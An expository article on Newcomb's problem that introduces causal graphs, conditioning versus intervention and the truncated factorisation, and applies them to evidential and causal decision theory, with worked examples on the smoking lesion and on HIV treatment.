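# Causal graphs of an agent's own decision in Newcomb's problem

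## Newcomb's problem and the parts of a causal graph

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. In this problem, two principles that normally lead to the same choice lead to opposite choices, and philosophers still disagree about which principle to keep. A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what, in which nodes represent variables and arrows represent influences. Statisticians use such graphs to distinguish causation from evidence, since one event can be evidence for another without causing it. Causal graphs suit Newcomb's problem because the dispute is about how much this difference should matter to someone making a choice.

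### The story and its conditions

The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast which it would be. On a forecast of one box the predictor put the million into the opaque box, and on a forecast of two the predictor left it empty. The agent knows all of this and cares only about the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results:

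| | Predictor forecast two boxes (opaque box empty) | Predictor forecast one box (opaque box full) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let A stand for the agent's act, P for the prediction, U for the payoff and Pr for probability.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists thirteen conditions that a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. Many of them close loopholes, such as a player thinking ahead to a later round or worrying about the predictor's wealth, but a few limit what a causal graph of the situation may contain.

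The predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and nobody can alter the contents afterwards. Neal insists that the agent then has ample time to think, because deliberation that began before the forecast might influence it. Some readers of *Scientific American* had noticed in the 1970s that this timing matters. Gardner (1974) printed Nozick's digest of their letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Several correspondents wrote that they would try hard to settle on one box if the forecast was still to come, but would take both if the predictor had finished before they considered the question.

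The predictor's accuracy, R, also has to hold for both kinds of agent:

Pr(P = one | A = one) = Pr(P = two | A = two) = R

A high overall success rate doesn't show that a predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer gets nothing.

Neal's predictor is part of the physical world and bases its forecast on an examination of the agent, perhaps with some knowledge of the agent's history. Nothing travels back in time, so the act does not affect the forecast. If the two match, it is because the predictor has learned something about the agent.

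### One box or two

The argument for taking one box relies on the predictor's record. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor has very probably foreseen this and put the million in. If the agent takes both, the predictor has very probably foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. So a one-boxer can expect about $1,000,000 and a two-boxer about $1,000. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate for the argument to work. If it is right with probability R, the expected payoff is R × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is better whenever R exceeds 0.5005. Many of the letter-writers did this calculation and considered the problem solved.

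The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and in either column of the table, taking both (the second row) is better by $1,000. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without looking at the signal, or even having the friend.

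Defenders of two-boxing do not expect to win the million. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) remarks that someone who has taken both boxes should then bet on having missed it. Taking one box would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the opaque box. Of the first 148 letters that Nozick read, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and the other 22 recommended some form of cheating or held that the problem or its predictor was impossible.

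The argument for one-boxing applies evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on the act, E[U | A = a]. The argument for two-boxing applies causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act whose causal effect gives the highest expected payoff. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines this expected payoff as the average payoff if an outside intervention set the act to a, usually written E[U | do(A = a)].

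Schwarz traces the disagreement to the table used to evaluate acts. The table's columns must be independent of its rows, which are the acts. Otherwise a student could reason, "Either I will pass or I won't, so studying is wasted effort." EDT requires the columns to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires causal independence. The columns in Newcomb's table are causally independent of the acts but strongly correlated with them, so causal decision theorists accept the table as it stands and evidential decision theorists do not.

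Nozick argues for the causal requirement with a different example. A man does not know whether S or T is his father. S died in middle age of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man somewhat prefers graduate school to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that he carries the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice can change only the man's estimate of who his father is. Nozick does not think the parallel settles Newcomb's problem. Anyone who uses it against one-boxing must still explain why Newcomb's case seems so much less clear, and one-boxers who rely on their own parallels must give the same kind of explanation.

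To compare such stories properly one needs a notation that shows correlation and influence together and does not let one pass for the other.

### Nodes, arrows and the joint distribution

The standard teaching example comes from Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*. It has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether the pavement is slippery. Someone has set the sprinkler in advance according to the season. The arrows are

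Season → Rain, Season → Sprinkler, Rain → Wet, Sprinkler → Wet, Wet → Slippery.

Each variable is a node. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents, so Rain and Sprinkler are the parents of Wet, and Season has none. A variable's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forwards. No route along the arrows may lead from a variable back to itself.

An arrow stands for direct influence, where "direct" is relative to the variables in the graph. Rain influences Slippery only through Wet. If we removed Wet, the graph would need an arrow from Rain to Slippery, even though nothing about the pavement had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) counts X as a parent of Y, with an arrow from X to Y, if changing X could make a difference to Y while all the other variables are held fixed at some values. Leaving out an arrow is also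 a claim, and often a stronger one. For example, omitting an arrow from Season to Slippery asserts that the time of year affects how slippery the pavement is only by making it wet.

What the graph does for probability is to break a large table into small ones. The joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values. By the chain rule of probability, anyone can write it as a product in which each variable is conditional on all the variables before it in some order. If each variable depends only on its parents among those earlier variables, the product shortens to one factor per variable:

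Pr(Season, Rain, Sprinkler, Wet, Slippery) = Pr(Season) × Pr(Rain | Season) × Pr(Sprinkler | Season) × Pr(Wet | Rain, Sprinkler) × Pr(Slippery | Wet)

This is the factorisation of the distribution according to the graph. With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the other variables, the full table has 64 entries, 63 of which can be chosen freely. The five factors require 17 numbers in total.

### The causal Markov condition

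The shortening was legitimate only under the causal Markov condition, the assumption that each variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. For someone who already knows that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained or that it is October doesn't help in guessing whether it is slippery. Wet is said to screen off Slippery from the rest.

A common justification for the Markov condition treats every variable as fixed by its parents and a set of background factors that the graph leaves out. For example, whether a sprinkler is on depends on the season, but also on background factors such as a jammed timer, a hosepipe ban or a forgetful gardener. Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition follows if the sets of background factors for different variables are independent of one another.

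The condition therefore depends on the graph including enough variables. If an omitted factor affects both the sprinkler and the rain, it belongs to both bundles and makes them dependent, so the factorisation gives wrong probabilities. Sjölander's remedy is to add a node for every common cause of every pair of variables. Yudkowsky's *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* (2012) similarly advises anyone who finds two variables more strongly correlated than the graph allows to draw an arrow between them, in either direction, or add a node for their common cause.

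Adding nodes does not always help. The Stanford entry describes pairs of quantum particles whose measured spins are correlated although no local common cause screens them off. It also notes that two totals that share an item will be correlated although neither causes the other, because they are not distinct quantities. In its third exception, the graph represents a common cause too coarsely. Two thermometers in one room agree because both respond to the temperature. If the graph records the temperature only as "hot" or "cold", that variable is still a common cause of the readings, but it does not screen them off from each other. Someone who knows that the room is hot and reads 31 degrees on one thermometer still learns a good deal about the other.

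### Open and blocked paths

Tracing paths through the graph shows what the Markov condition implies for variables that are far apart. A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. At each intermediate variable, the two arrows on the path form one of three shapes.

In a chain, such as Rain → Wet → Slippery, the arrows all point in the same direction. Rain is evidence that the pavement is slippery only until one knows whether the pavement is wet. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

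With a common cause, such as Rain ← Season → Sprinkler, the arrows point outwards from the middle variable. Neither rain nor the sprinkler causes the other, but they are correlated over the year because a running sprinkler suggests a dry season, when rain is unlikely. Here too, knowing the middle variable blocks the path, so within a single season the sprinkler's state gives no information about whether it will rain.

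In the collider, Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler, the path is instead blocked by default, and learning the common effect opens it. Suppose the season is fixed, rain and sprinkler each have a probability of 1/2, independently, and either is enough to wet the pavement. If the pavement is found wet, three equally likely combinations remain, and it rained in two of them, so the probability of rain is 2/3. Learning that the sprinkler was off then raises this probability to 1, while learning that it was on lowers it to 1/2. The sprinkler's state has become evidence about the rain, though the sprinkler still doesn't influence the rain. Pearl notes that the same thing happens at a graduate school that admits people for either high grades or musical talent. The two will be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated in the general population.

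A set of known variables blocks a path of any length if the path contains a known variable that is the middle of a chain or a common cause, or a collider that is unknown and has no known descendants. Descendants matter because finding the pavement slippery opens the path between Rain and Sprinkler, just as finding it wet does. If the known variables block every path between X and Y, then X and Y are d-separated by those variables and therefore independent given them. Stern restates the result in *The Chances of Choices*: two variables must be independent unless one directly or indirectly causes the other, they share a cause, or somebody has conditioned on a common effect of the two.

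The rule can guarantee that two variables are independent, but not that they are dependent. If X influences Z along two routes whose effects cancel exactly, X and Z are uncorrelated even though the paths are open. This requires precisely tuned numbers, and Pearl considers it unlikely in practice.

### The same distribution, different arrows

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines a Bayesian network as an acyclic graph according to which a distribution factorises. This definition doesn't require the arrows to be causal, and many graphs can satisfy it for the same distribution. For example, if X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known, then X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all fit equally well.

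Two graphs are interchangeable in this sense when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. In Pearl's example, the graph still fits the distribution after Season → Rain is reversed. If Wet → Slippery were reversed, Slippery and Rain would be parents of Wet with no arrow between them, and the graph would imply independences that do not hold.

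A time order removes much of this freedom, since causes come before their effects. The Stanford entry cites a theorem of Pearl's that the time order and the probability distribution together determine the graph under certain conditions. The graph must satisfy the Markov condition, have no superfluous arrows, and omit no common cause, and every combination of values must have positive probability. A predictor who never errs would violate the last condition, because a one-box prediction and a two-box act would have zero probability of occurring together.

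For pure prediction, it doesn't matter which of several equivalent graphs is the true one. Suppose half the days of the year fall in a dry season, with rain on 10% of them, and half in a rainy season, with rain on 50%. Then 5% of all days are rainy days in the dry season. With the arrow Season → Rain, we calculate that figure as 1/2 × 1/10. With the arrow Rain → Season, we calculate it as 3/10 × 1/6, since it rains on 30% of days and a sixth of those fall in the dry season. The two graphs also agree on every other combination of season and rain, so we couldn't tell them apart from any number of weather records.

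Suppose someone seeds the clouds so that it rains every day. If the causal arrow is Season → Rain, half the days still belong to the dry season, but if it is Rain → Season, the dry season shrinks to a sixth of the year. Only the first prediction is reasonable, and we can't determine that from the joint distribution alone.

A causal graph, or causal Bayesian network, is a Bayesian network that also gives the right distribution after any outside intervention on its variables. Pearl states explicitly that this requires a stronger assumption than any fact about correlations, namely that each variable depends on its parents through its own mechanism, which someone could alter without changing the others.

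## Observing an act and setting it: two calculations on one graph

The cloud-seeding example used an unstated rule for interventions. Decision theorists often illustrate the rule with the smoking lesion, a problem in which people mostly agree on what causes what and on the right choice.

In the usual version, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people carry a gene (the "lesion") that makes them more likely to smoke and also more likely to develop cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and who doesn't know whether they carry the gene, has to decide whether to smoke. The arrows are

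Gene → Smoking, Gene → Cancer.

Statisticians would call this confounding, as Sjölander notes. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, mentions a similar idea once proposed about the real world, that an unobserved genotype causes both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Because smoking is now known to cause lung cancer, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prefer an example in which an agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, and a parasite makes its hosts both unwell and fond of cats.

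Suppose 200 people in 1,000 carry the gene. Of the carriers, 160 smoke, and so do 160 of the 800 non-carriers. Cancer develops in 40% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, whether they smoke or not.

To condition on smoking, we keep the 320 smokers and ignore everyone else. Half of them are carriers, so we expect 64 cancers among the carriers and 16 among the rest. A smoker's chance of cancer is therefore 80 in 320, or 25%. The 680 non-smokers include only 40 carriers, and the same calculation gives 80 cancers in 680, or about 12%.

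Now suppose a tyrant intervenes by forcing all 1,000 people to smoke. There are still 200 carriers, so 80 carriers and 80 non-carriers get cancer, or 16% of everyone. If the tyrant intervenes by banning smoking instead, the rate is also 16%.

If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100, conditioning gives smoking an expected payoff of 1 − 25 = −24 and abstaining about −12, so an agent who follows EDT in this way abstains. Intervening gives smoking −15 and abstaining −16, so an agent who follows CDT smokes. Most people side with CDT here, because abstaining doesn't improve the agent's health.

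David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news", or choosing acts because they would be good news and not because they do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rest the objection on Newcomb's problem, where several rival theories also recommend taking only one box.

### Deleting one factor

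The joint distribution in the smoking example is

Pr(Gene, Smoking, Cancer) = Pr(Gene) × Pr(Smoking | Gene) × Pr(Cancer | Gene).

The tyrant's order makes the middle factor obsolete, since genes no longer influence who smokes. It does not change how common the gene is or how often carriers fall ill. So we delete the middle factor and keep the other two:

Pr(Gene, Cancer | do(Smoking = yes)) = Pr(Gene) × Pr(Cancer | Gene).

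The general rule works the same way. We find the distribution under do(A = a) by writing the joint distribution as one factor per variable, deleting the factor for A, and substituting a for A wherever it appears as a parent in another factor. Everything else stays unchanged. The result is usually called the truncated factorisation. Several fields arrived at it separately, and *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) also lists the names g-formula and manipulated density.

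Pearl justifies the rule by assuming that each variable has its own mechanism, which he writes as an equation. An intervention removes one variable's equation and puts a fixed value for that variable into the others. It can therefore change the probabilities only of that variable's descendants. Cancer is not a descendant of smoking in this graph, so its probability stays at 16%. Pearl credits the economists Strotz and Wold with first describing interventions as "wiping out" equations, in 1960.

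Conditioning, by contrast, keeps every factor, discards the cases in which A has a value other than the one observed, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because the discarded cases may differ systematically from the rest, as the non-smokers do here, conditioning can change our beliefs about causes of A.

As with the cloud-seeding, the rule works only if the arrows are causal. If we drew the arrow from Smoking to Gene instead, deleting the factor for Smoking would leave a 25% cancer rate under do(Smoking = yes), as if taking up smoking could give people the gene. For this reason Everitt and colleagues define the do-operator only for distributions that come with a causal graph.

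Peña, in *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, derives an equivalent formula that is often easier to use. Calculate the expected payoff of the act separately for each value of its direct causes, then average the results using the probabilities those causes had before the act. If the act A has a single direct cause C, the two calculations are:

E[U | A = a] = Σ Pr(C = c | A = a) × E[U | A = a, C = c]

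E[U | do(A = a)] = Σ Pr(C = c) × E[U | A = a, C = c]

Both sums run over the values of C and differ only in their weights. Conditioning uses the probability of C after learning of the act, and intervening uses the probability of C before learning of it.

### Newcomb's problem worked both ways

In Newcomb's problem, let C be the agent's predisposition, the feature that the predictor detects and that later influences the choice. The arrows are

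C → A, C → P, A → U, P → U,

and the joint distribution is

Pr(C, A, P, U) = Pr(C) × Pr(A | C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(U | A, P).

Suppose the agent is predisposed to one-boxing with probability 0.5, and the act and the prediction each match that predisposition with probability 0.95. The last factor is the payoff table, because A and P determine the amount of money.

Suppose the agent takes one box. There are four combinations of predisposition and prediction:

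| Predisposition C | Prediction P | Probability, jointly with A = one | Probability given A = one | Probability under do(A = one) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.45125 | 0.9025 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | $1,000,000 |
| one | two | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.02375 | 0.0475 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | $0 |
| two | one | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | $1,000,000 |
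| two | two | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02375 | 0.0475 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | $0 |

The joint probabilities add up to 0.5, the overall probability of one-boxing, so conditioning divides each of them by 0.5. The million is in the box in the rows where P = one, and therefore

Pr(million | A = one) = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.

For two-boxing, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.05 that the agent was predisposed to one-boxing after all and 0.95 that they were not. The predictor foresees one box with probability 0.95 for the one kind of agent and 0.05 for the other, so

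Pr(million | A = two) = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

The expected payoffs by conditioning are

E[U | A = one] = 0.905 × $1,000,000 = $905,000

E[U | A = two] = 0.095 × $1,001,000 + 0.905 × $1,000 = $96,000.

To intervene, we delete Pr(A | C). This leaves Pr(C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(U | A = a, P), and the probability of the million is the same for both acts:

Pr(million | do(A = a)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

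The expected payoffs are

E[U | do(A = one)] = 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

E[U | do(A = two)] = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

So EDT recommends one box by a margin of $809,000, and CDT recommends two by a margin of $1,000.

Two-boxing's $1,000 advantage under intervention does not depend on the numbers we chose. Let q be the prior probability of a one-boxing predisposition. Whichever act we set, the million is in the box with probability 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × (0.05 + 0.9q), and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. With q = 0.9 the figures are $860,000 and $861,000, and with q = 0.1 they are $140,000 and $141,000. Changing the predictor's accuracy would also change both figures by the same amount.

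The result of conditioning depends on the prior. With q = 0.9, one-boxing is worth about $945,000 and two-boxing about $340,000. The predictor is right about 94% of one-boxers but only 66% of two-boxers, because many two-boxers were predisposed to one-box and acted out of character. In this graph, the predictor is equally accurate for both acts, as Neal's conditions require, only when q = 0.5. If q is 0 or 1, the agent already knows C and the act reveals nothing further about the prediction, so conditioning gives the same result as intervening.

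If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, conditioning on the act favours taking one box whenever that accuracy, R, exceeds 0.5005. The two expected payoffs are equal at that value, where R × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000.

In the running example R is 0.905 rather than 0.95, because the predictor doesn't see the act. The prediction is right if both A and P match the predisposition or if neither does, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05². If we lower both matching probabilities together, R falls to 0.5005 when they reach about 0.516. A slight tendency to act in character and a slight ability to detect character are therefore enough for R to reach 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues argue that weak predictors of this sort are common, citing employers who judge whether staff are trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend.

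The whole dispute is over what the agent should believe about the hidden state, C. A common argument for CDT is that an act under my direct control should not alter my beliefs about things it does not affect. The evidentialist can answer that one-boxing is more likely for some predispositions than for others, so it is evidence about which of them I have, whatever the direction of the arrows. Each argument correctly describes one of the calculations, but neither shows that a person making a choice should use it.

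The two calculations also differ when an act has zero probability. Conditioning on such an act is undefined, so Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every available act a nonzero probability. An agent certain of taking two boxes could not evaluate one-boxing by conditioning. The truncated factorisation does not have this limitation, because it deletes the factor that gives the act its probability.

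### Intervention as one more thing to observe

We can also calculate the effect of an intervention by ordinary conditioning if we add the intervention to the graph. Let F be a new node with three values, an arrow into A and no parents. When F is "idle", the act depends on the predisposition as before. Whatever C is, the agent takes one box when F is "set to one" and both boxes when F is "set to two".

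The enlarged distribution is

Pr(F) × Pr(C) × Pr(A | C, F) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(U | A, P).

Now condition on F = set to one. We divide by Pr(F = set to one), which cancels the first factor. The third factor equals 1 for A = one, since the act is certain. What remains is

Pr(C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(U | A = one, P),

which is the truncated factorisation for do(A = one). The prior probability of F has dropped out, so as Peña says, any prior will do (provided it is not zero for the value in question).

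This works because A is a collider on the path F → A ← C, which makes F and C independent. Learning that someone has set the act therefore gives us no information about the predisposition. Learning afterwards that the agent took one box gives us none either, because we already knew that they would.

Suppose F is idle 80% of the time and takes each of its other two values 10% of the time. An observer who sees the agent take one box, but does not know the value of F, should assign the million a probability of 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.824. Learning that F was idle raises this to 0.905, while learning that F was set to one lowers it to 0.5.

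Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, builds an approach to causation on this kind of node, though he treats F as a label for the circumstances in which data arise and gives it no probabilities. He says there is no confounding when the outcome, given the act, has the same distribution whether F is idle or set. Newcomb's problem fails this test, since the probability of the million is 0.905 when F is idle and 0.5 when it is set.

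With F in the graph, EDT and CDT can both use the same formula for conditional expected payoff. EDT conditions on A = one alone, while CDT conditions on F = set to one, so they differ on whether a real choice counts as an intervention.

### Shpitser's patients

Outside thought experiments, people usually have to estimate the probabilities from records. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, argues that EDT fails at even ordinary problems of this kind, such as deciding whether to give patients a drug based on an observational study. His example in online debates is HAART, a combination of drugs against HIV. Doctors give HAART to patients who are already very sick and die more often than others, so HAART appears to kill people if we condition on treatment.

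His full version has two stages. Researchers first assign treatment at random. Later they measure each patient's vital signs, and doctors use those signs to decide who receives treatment in the second stage. Some of the patients then die. The patients' underlying health affects both their vital signs and their chance of dying, but nobody has recorded it. A doctor must then choose treatment for both stages for a new patient from the same population, without any further information.

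Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose the first treatment reduces the share of patients with poor vital signs from 60% to 40%. Doctors then give the second treatment to 90% of the patients with poor signs and 10% of those with good signs. Among patients with poor signs, 40% die with the second treatment and 50% without it. Among those with good signs, the figures are 5% and 10%. Treatment therefore helps at both stages.

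In the records, however, 35% of the patients who had both treatments died, compared with only 16% of those who had neither. Six in seven of the patients with both treatments had poor vital signs, compared with one in seven of those with neither.

The truncated factorisation deletes the factors for the two treatments and keeps those for vital signs and death. For patients who receive both treatments, it gives

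0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19,

and for patients who receive neither,

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34.

So treating the new patient twice lowers the risk of death from 34% to 19%. We did not need to observe anybody's underlying health, because the doctors had relied only on the vital signs.

A more familiar correction compares patients with the same vital signs, then averages over the vital signs of all patients, half of whom had poor ones. That gives 22.5% with both treatments and 30% with neither, which understates the benefit by half. It treats vital signs as fixed, although the first treatment improves them. The right calculation depends on which variables influence which.

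Shpitser challenged defenders of EDT to state it as a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow from the description of a problem to an act. Under the standard definition, as he reads it, someone following EDT compares the 35% with the 16% and withholds the drugs. In Shpitser's view, a defender who avoids this result by appealing to confounders or causes has switched to CDT without admitting it.

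His case is strong because the records alone cannot settle the answer. Peña gives a pair of models that shows this, retold here as a medical story. Half the population has a hidden trait, and in both models the people with the trait take a pill and nobody else does. In the first model, people die if they have the trait but don't take the pill, or take the pill but don't have the trait. In the second, nobody dies, with or without the pill. The records are identical, since everyone survives in both models. But if a doctor gave the pill to everybody, half would die in the first model and none in the second. No procedure that uses only the records could give the doctor the right answer in both models.

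### The right reference class

Evidentialists reply that this was never their procedure. EDT tells an agent to condition on everything they know, including that the act is their own. The doctor needs the probability that this patient will die if treated by this doctor, given everything the doctor knows, not the death rate among treated patients in a file. Those patients are the wrong reference class because other doctors chose them for treatment based on their vital signs, and this doctor is not choosing the patient that way.

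Statisticians face the same issue. Dawid imagines deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache, with data on other people who did or did not take it. Even if the group as a whole resembles him, those who took aspirin may not, since perhaps only people with severe headaches took it. He can use the data directly only if he can regard himself as similar, in every relevant respect before treatment, to both those who took aspirin and those who did not.

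The reply works for HAART. The new doctor knows nothing about the patient's underlying health, so the patient's health cannot influence the doctor's decision, and the graph of this decision has no arrow from health to treatment. Conditioning on the doctor's own act then leaves the probabilities of health unchanged. The doctor gets 19% and 34% by conditioning, and treats the patient.

An evidentialist can also meet Shpitser's demand for explicit steps. The agent draws a graph of their own situation with their act as one of the nodes, conditions on each available act together with everything they have observed, and chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. Most of the difficulty is in drawing the graph. The doctor needs causal knowledge to do this, because they have to know that what the records show about how vital signs respond to treatment and how often patients with given signs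 die will still hold, but that the old rule for assigning treatment will not.

Shpitser is therefore right that conditional frequencies in a data set are no basis for a decision theory. But an evidentialist can use causal knowledge to work out a probability, as they might use chemistry or arithmetic, without becoming a causal decision theorist, because they still choose by conditional expectation.

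The smoking lesion is a harder test. The evidentialist can say that the statistics describe people who smoke on impulse or out of habit, so an agent who follows EDT and abstains because of the correlation is relying on data about people who decide differently. If everyone in a population followed EDT, had the same tastes and knew nothing of their own genes, they would all make the same choice, and smoking would not be correlated with the gene among them.

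But this argument can exclude too much. Suppose that everyone who has fallen off a certain cliff was drunk, and that they all died. A sober agent who follows EDT belongs to a different reference class, but should still expect the fall to be fatal. Falling causes death however one comes to fall, whereas smoking is correlated with cancer only because the gene makes both more likely. The evidentialist can draw this distinction, but again needs the graph's arrows to do so. And if the story stipulates that the gene works through deliberation, so that careful followers of EDT also smoke more often when they carry it, choosing a narrower reference class won't remove the correlation.

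Newcomb's problem normally includes a stipulation of that kind. The predictor's record covers people who reason just as this agent does, and the predictor has examined this agent. The forecasts don't fail for any narrower class of similar agents. So an evidentialist who has conditioned on everything, and who treats the HIV patient exactly as Shpitser would, still expects $905,000 from taking one box and $96,000 from taking both.

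## How to turn the story into a graph

The two calculations used the graph C → A, C → P, A → U, P → U. The story of the boxes doesn't mention a predisposition C, and a different graph could have given different answers. Five steps lead from the story to the graph:

1. List the variables, and state how someone could measure each one and how someone could set it.
2. Draw an arrow from X to Y only if setting X differently would change Y while all the other variables stay fixed.
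3. If two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, add their common cause, and apply the first two steps to it.
4. Write an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of its parents and an error term. The error terms must be independent of one another.
5. Work out which independences the graph implies, and check each of them against the story.

### Act, prediction and payoff

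MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model needs two operations for every variable, one for measuring it and one for intervening on it. For a sprinkler these are obvious. For a person's choice they are worth writing down:

| Variable | How to measure it | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Act, A | Watch which boxes the agent takes | Toss a coin once the predictor has finished, and make the agent take the boxes it selects |
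| Prediction, P | Read the predictor's written forecast | Bribe an assistant to swap the forecast before anyone fills the boxes |
| Payoff, U | Count the agent's money | Add or remove money at the exit |

If the predictor could foresee the coin toss, the forecast would change along with the act, and we would set two variables when we meant to set one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require that the person who assigns the acts be outside the system. Pure randomness does not guarantee this. *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* gives the example of a thermal noise generator whose output somebody writes down and reuses in a second experiment on the same people. The numbers are still random, but they are now related to something else that affects the subjects.

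The contents of the opaque box don't need a node, because they always match the forecast. If a careless assistant sometimes filled the box wrongly, a possibility Neal mentions, we would have to add a node for the contents between P and U.

Changing the act while holding the forecast fixed changes the payoff by $1,000, so we draw an arrow A → U. Changing the forecast while holding the act fixed changes the payoff by $1,000,000, so we also draw an arrow P → U. Changing the payoff affects neither the act nor the forecast, since both have already happened, so no arrow leaves U.

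Sjölander draws no arrow from the act (A) to the forecast (P), because the predictor made the forecast earlier and it stays the same if the coin makes the agent take two boxes instead of one. Sjölander also leaves out the arrow from P to A, because the agent can't see the forecast and chooses as before if the assistant swaps it. If the opaque box were transparent, the agent could react to its contents, and we would need an arrow P → A. The graph so far is A → U ← P.

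### From correlation to a common cause

This graph wrongly implies that the predictor does no better than chance, because U is a collider and blocks the only path between A and P. Adding an arrow A → P would give the right probabilities, and MacDermott and colleagues draw that graph as a Bayesian network. But they note that neither this arrow nor an arrow P → A would be causal.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for such cases in a 1956 book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent. An earlier entry, *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010), gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together, which suggests a shared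 source underground. *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* applies the same reasoning to a supposed psychic who names a card before looking at it. Either the card influences the guess, the guess influences the card, or something else influences both.

Selecting cases by a common effect also creates correlations. Suppose the predictor's published record listed only people who left with exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000. According to the payoff table, these are the people whose act matched the forecast, so even a predictor who tossed coins would have a perfect record. The record in the story covers everyone, so we can rule out selection, and a common cause is the only explanation left.

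The 2010 entry says that the common cause principle does not seem to be universally valid and that there is no agreement about when it is. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, another page of the encyclopedia, lists the probabilistic conditions that the principle sets for a common cause, such as making each of the two events more likely. But some common causes fail these conditions, and some variables that meet them are not common causes. So the predictor's record gives us a reason to look for a common cause C, but we need the story to find out what it is.

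In the story, the predictor examines the agent. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) describes a predictor who runs an algorithm on variables from their own past that they believe are correlated with the agent's future choice. In the graph, C stands for those variables.

C also has to go through the first two steps. We can measure it by repeating the predictor's examination, and set it by, for example, training the agent in one theory of choice a month before the examination. This training would change what agents choose and what the predictor forecasts, so we draw C → A and C → P. It would not change the money if the act and the forecast were held fixed, so there is no arrow from C to U. Nothing the agent does later can alter what the examination found. This completes the four-node graph. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* uses the same four nodes, calling C "You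 (yesterday)" and A "You (today)", but assumes for simplicity that yesterday's person completely determines today's choice.

### An equation for each variable

Sjölander regards a causal diagram without further specification as merely a heuristic device. He makes it precise with structural equations, which in the letters used here are

C := f_C(ε_C)

A := f_A(C, ε_A)

P := f_P(C, ε_P)

U := $1,000 × [A = two] + $1,000,000 × [P = one]

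Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side causally determines the left, not the reverse. Each ε is an error term for the background factors that the graph leaves out. U has no error term because the act and the forecast determine the money exactly. Sjölander's own equations for Newcomb's problem have more variables, including the agent's beliefs and decision theory.

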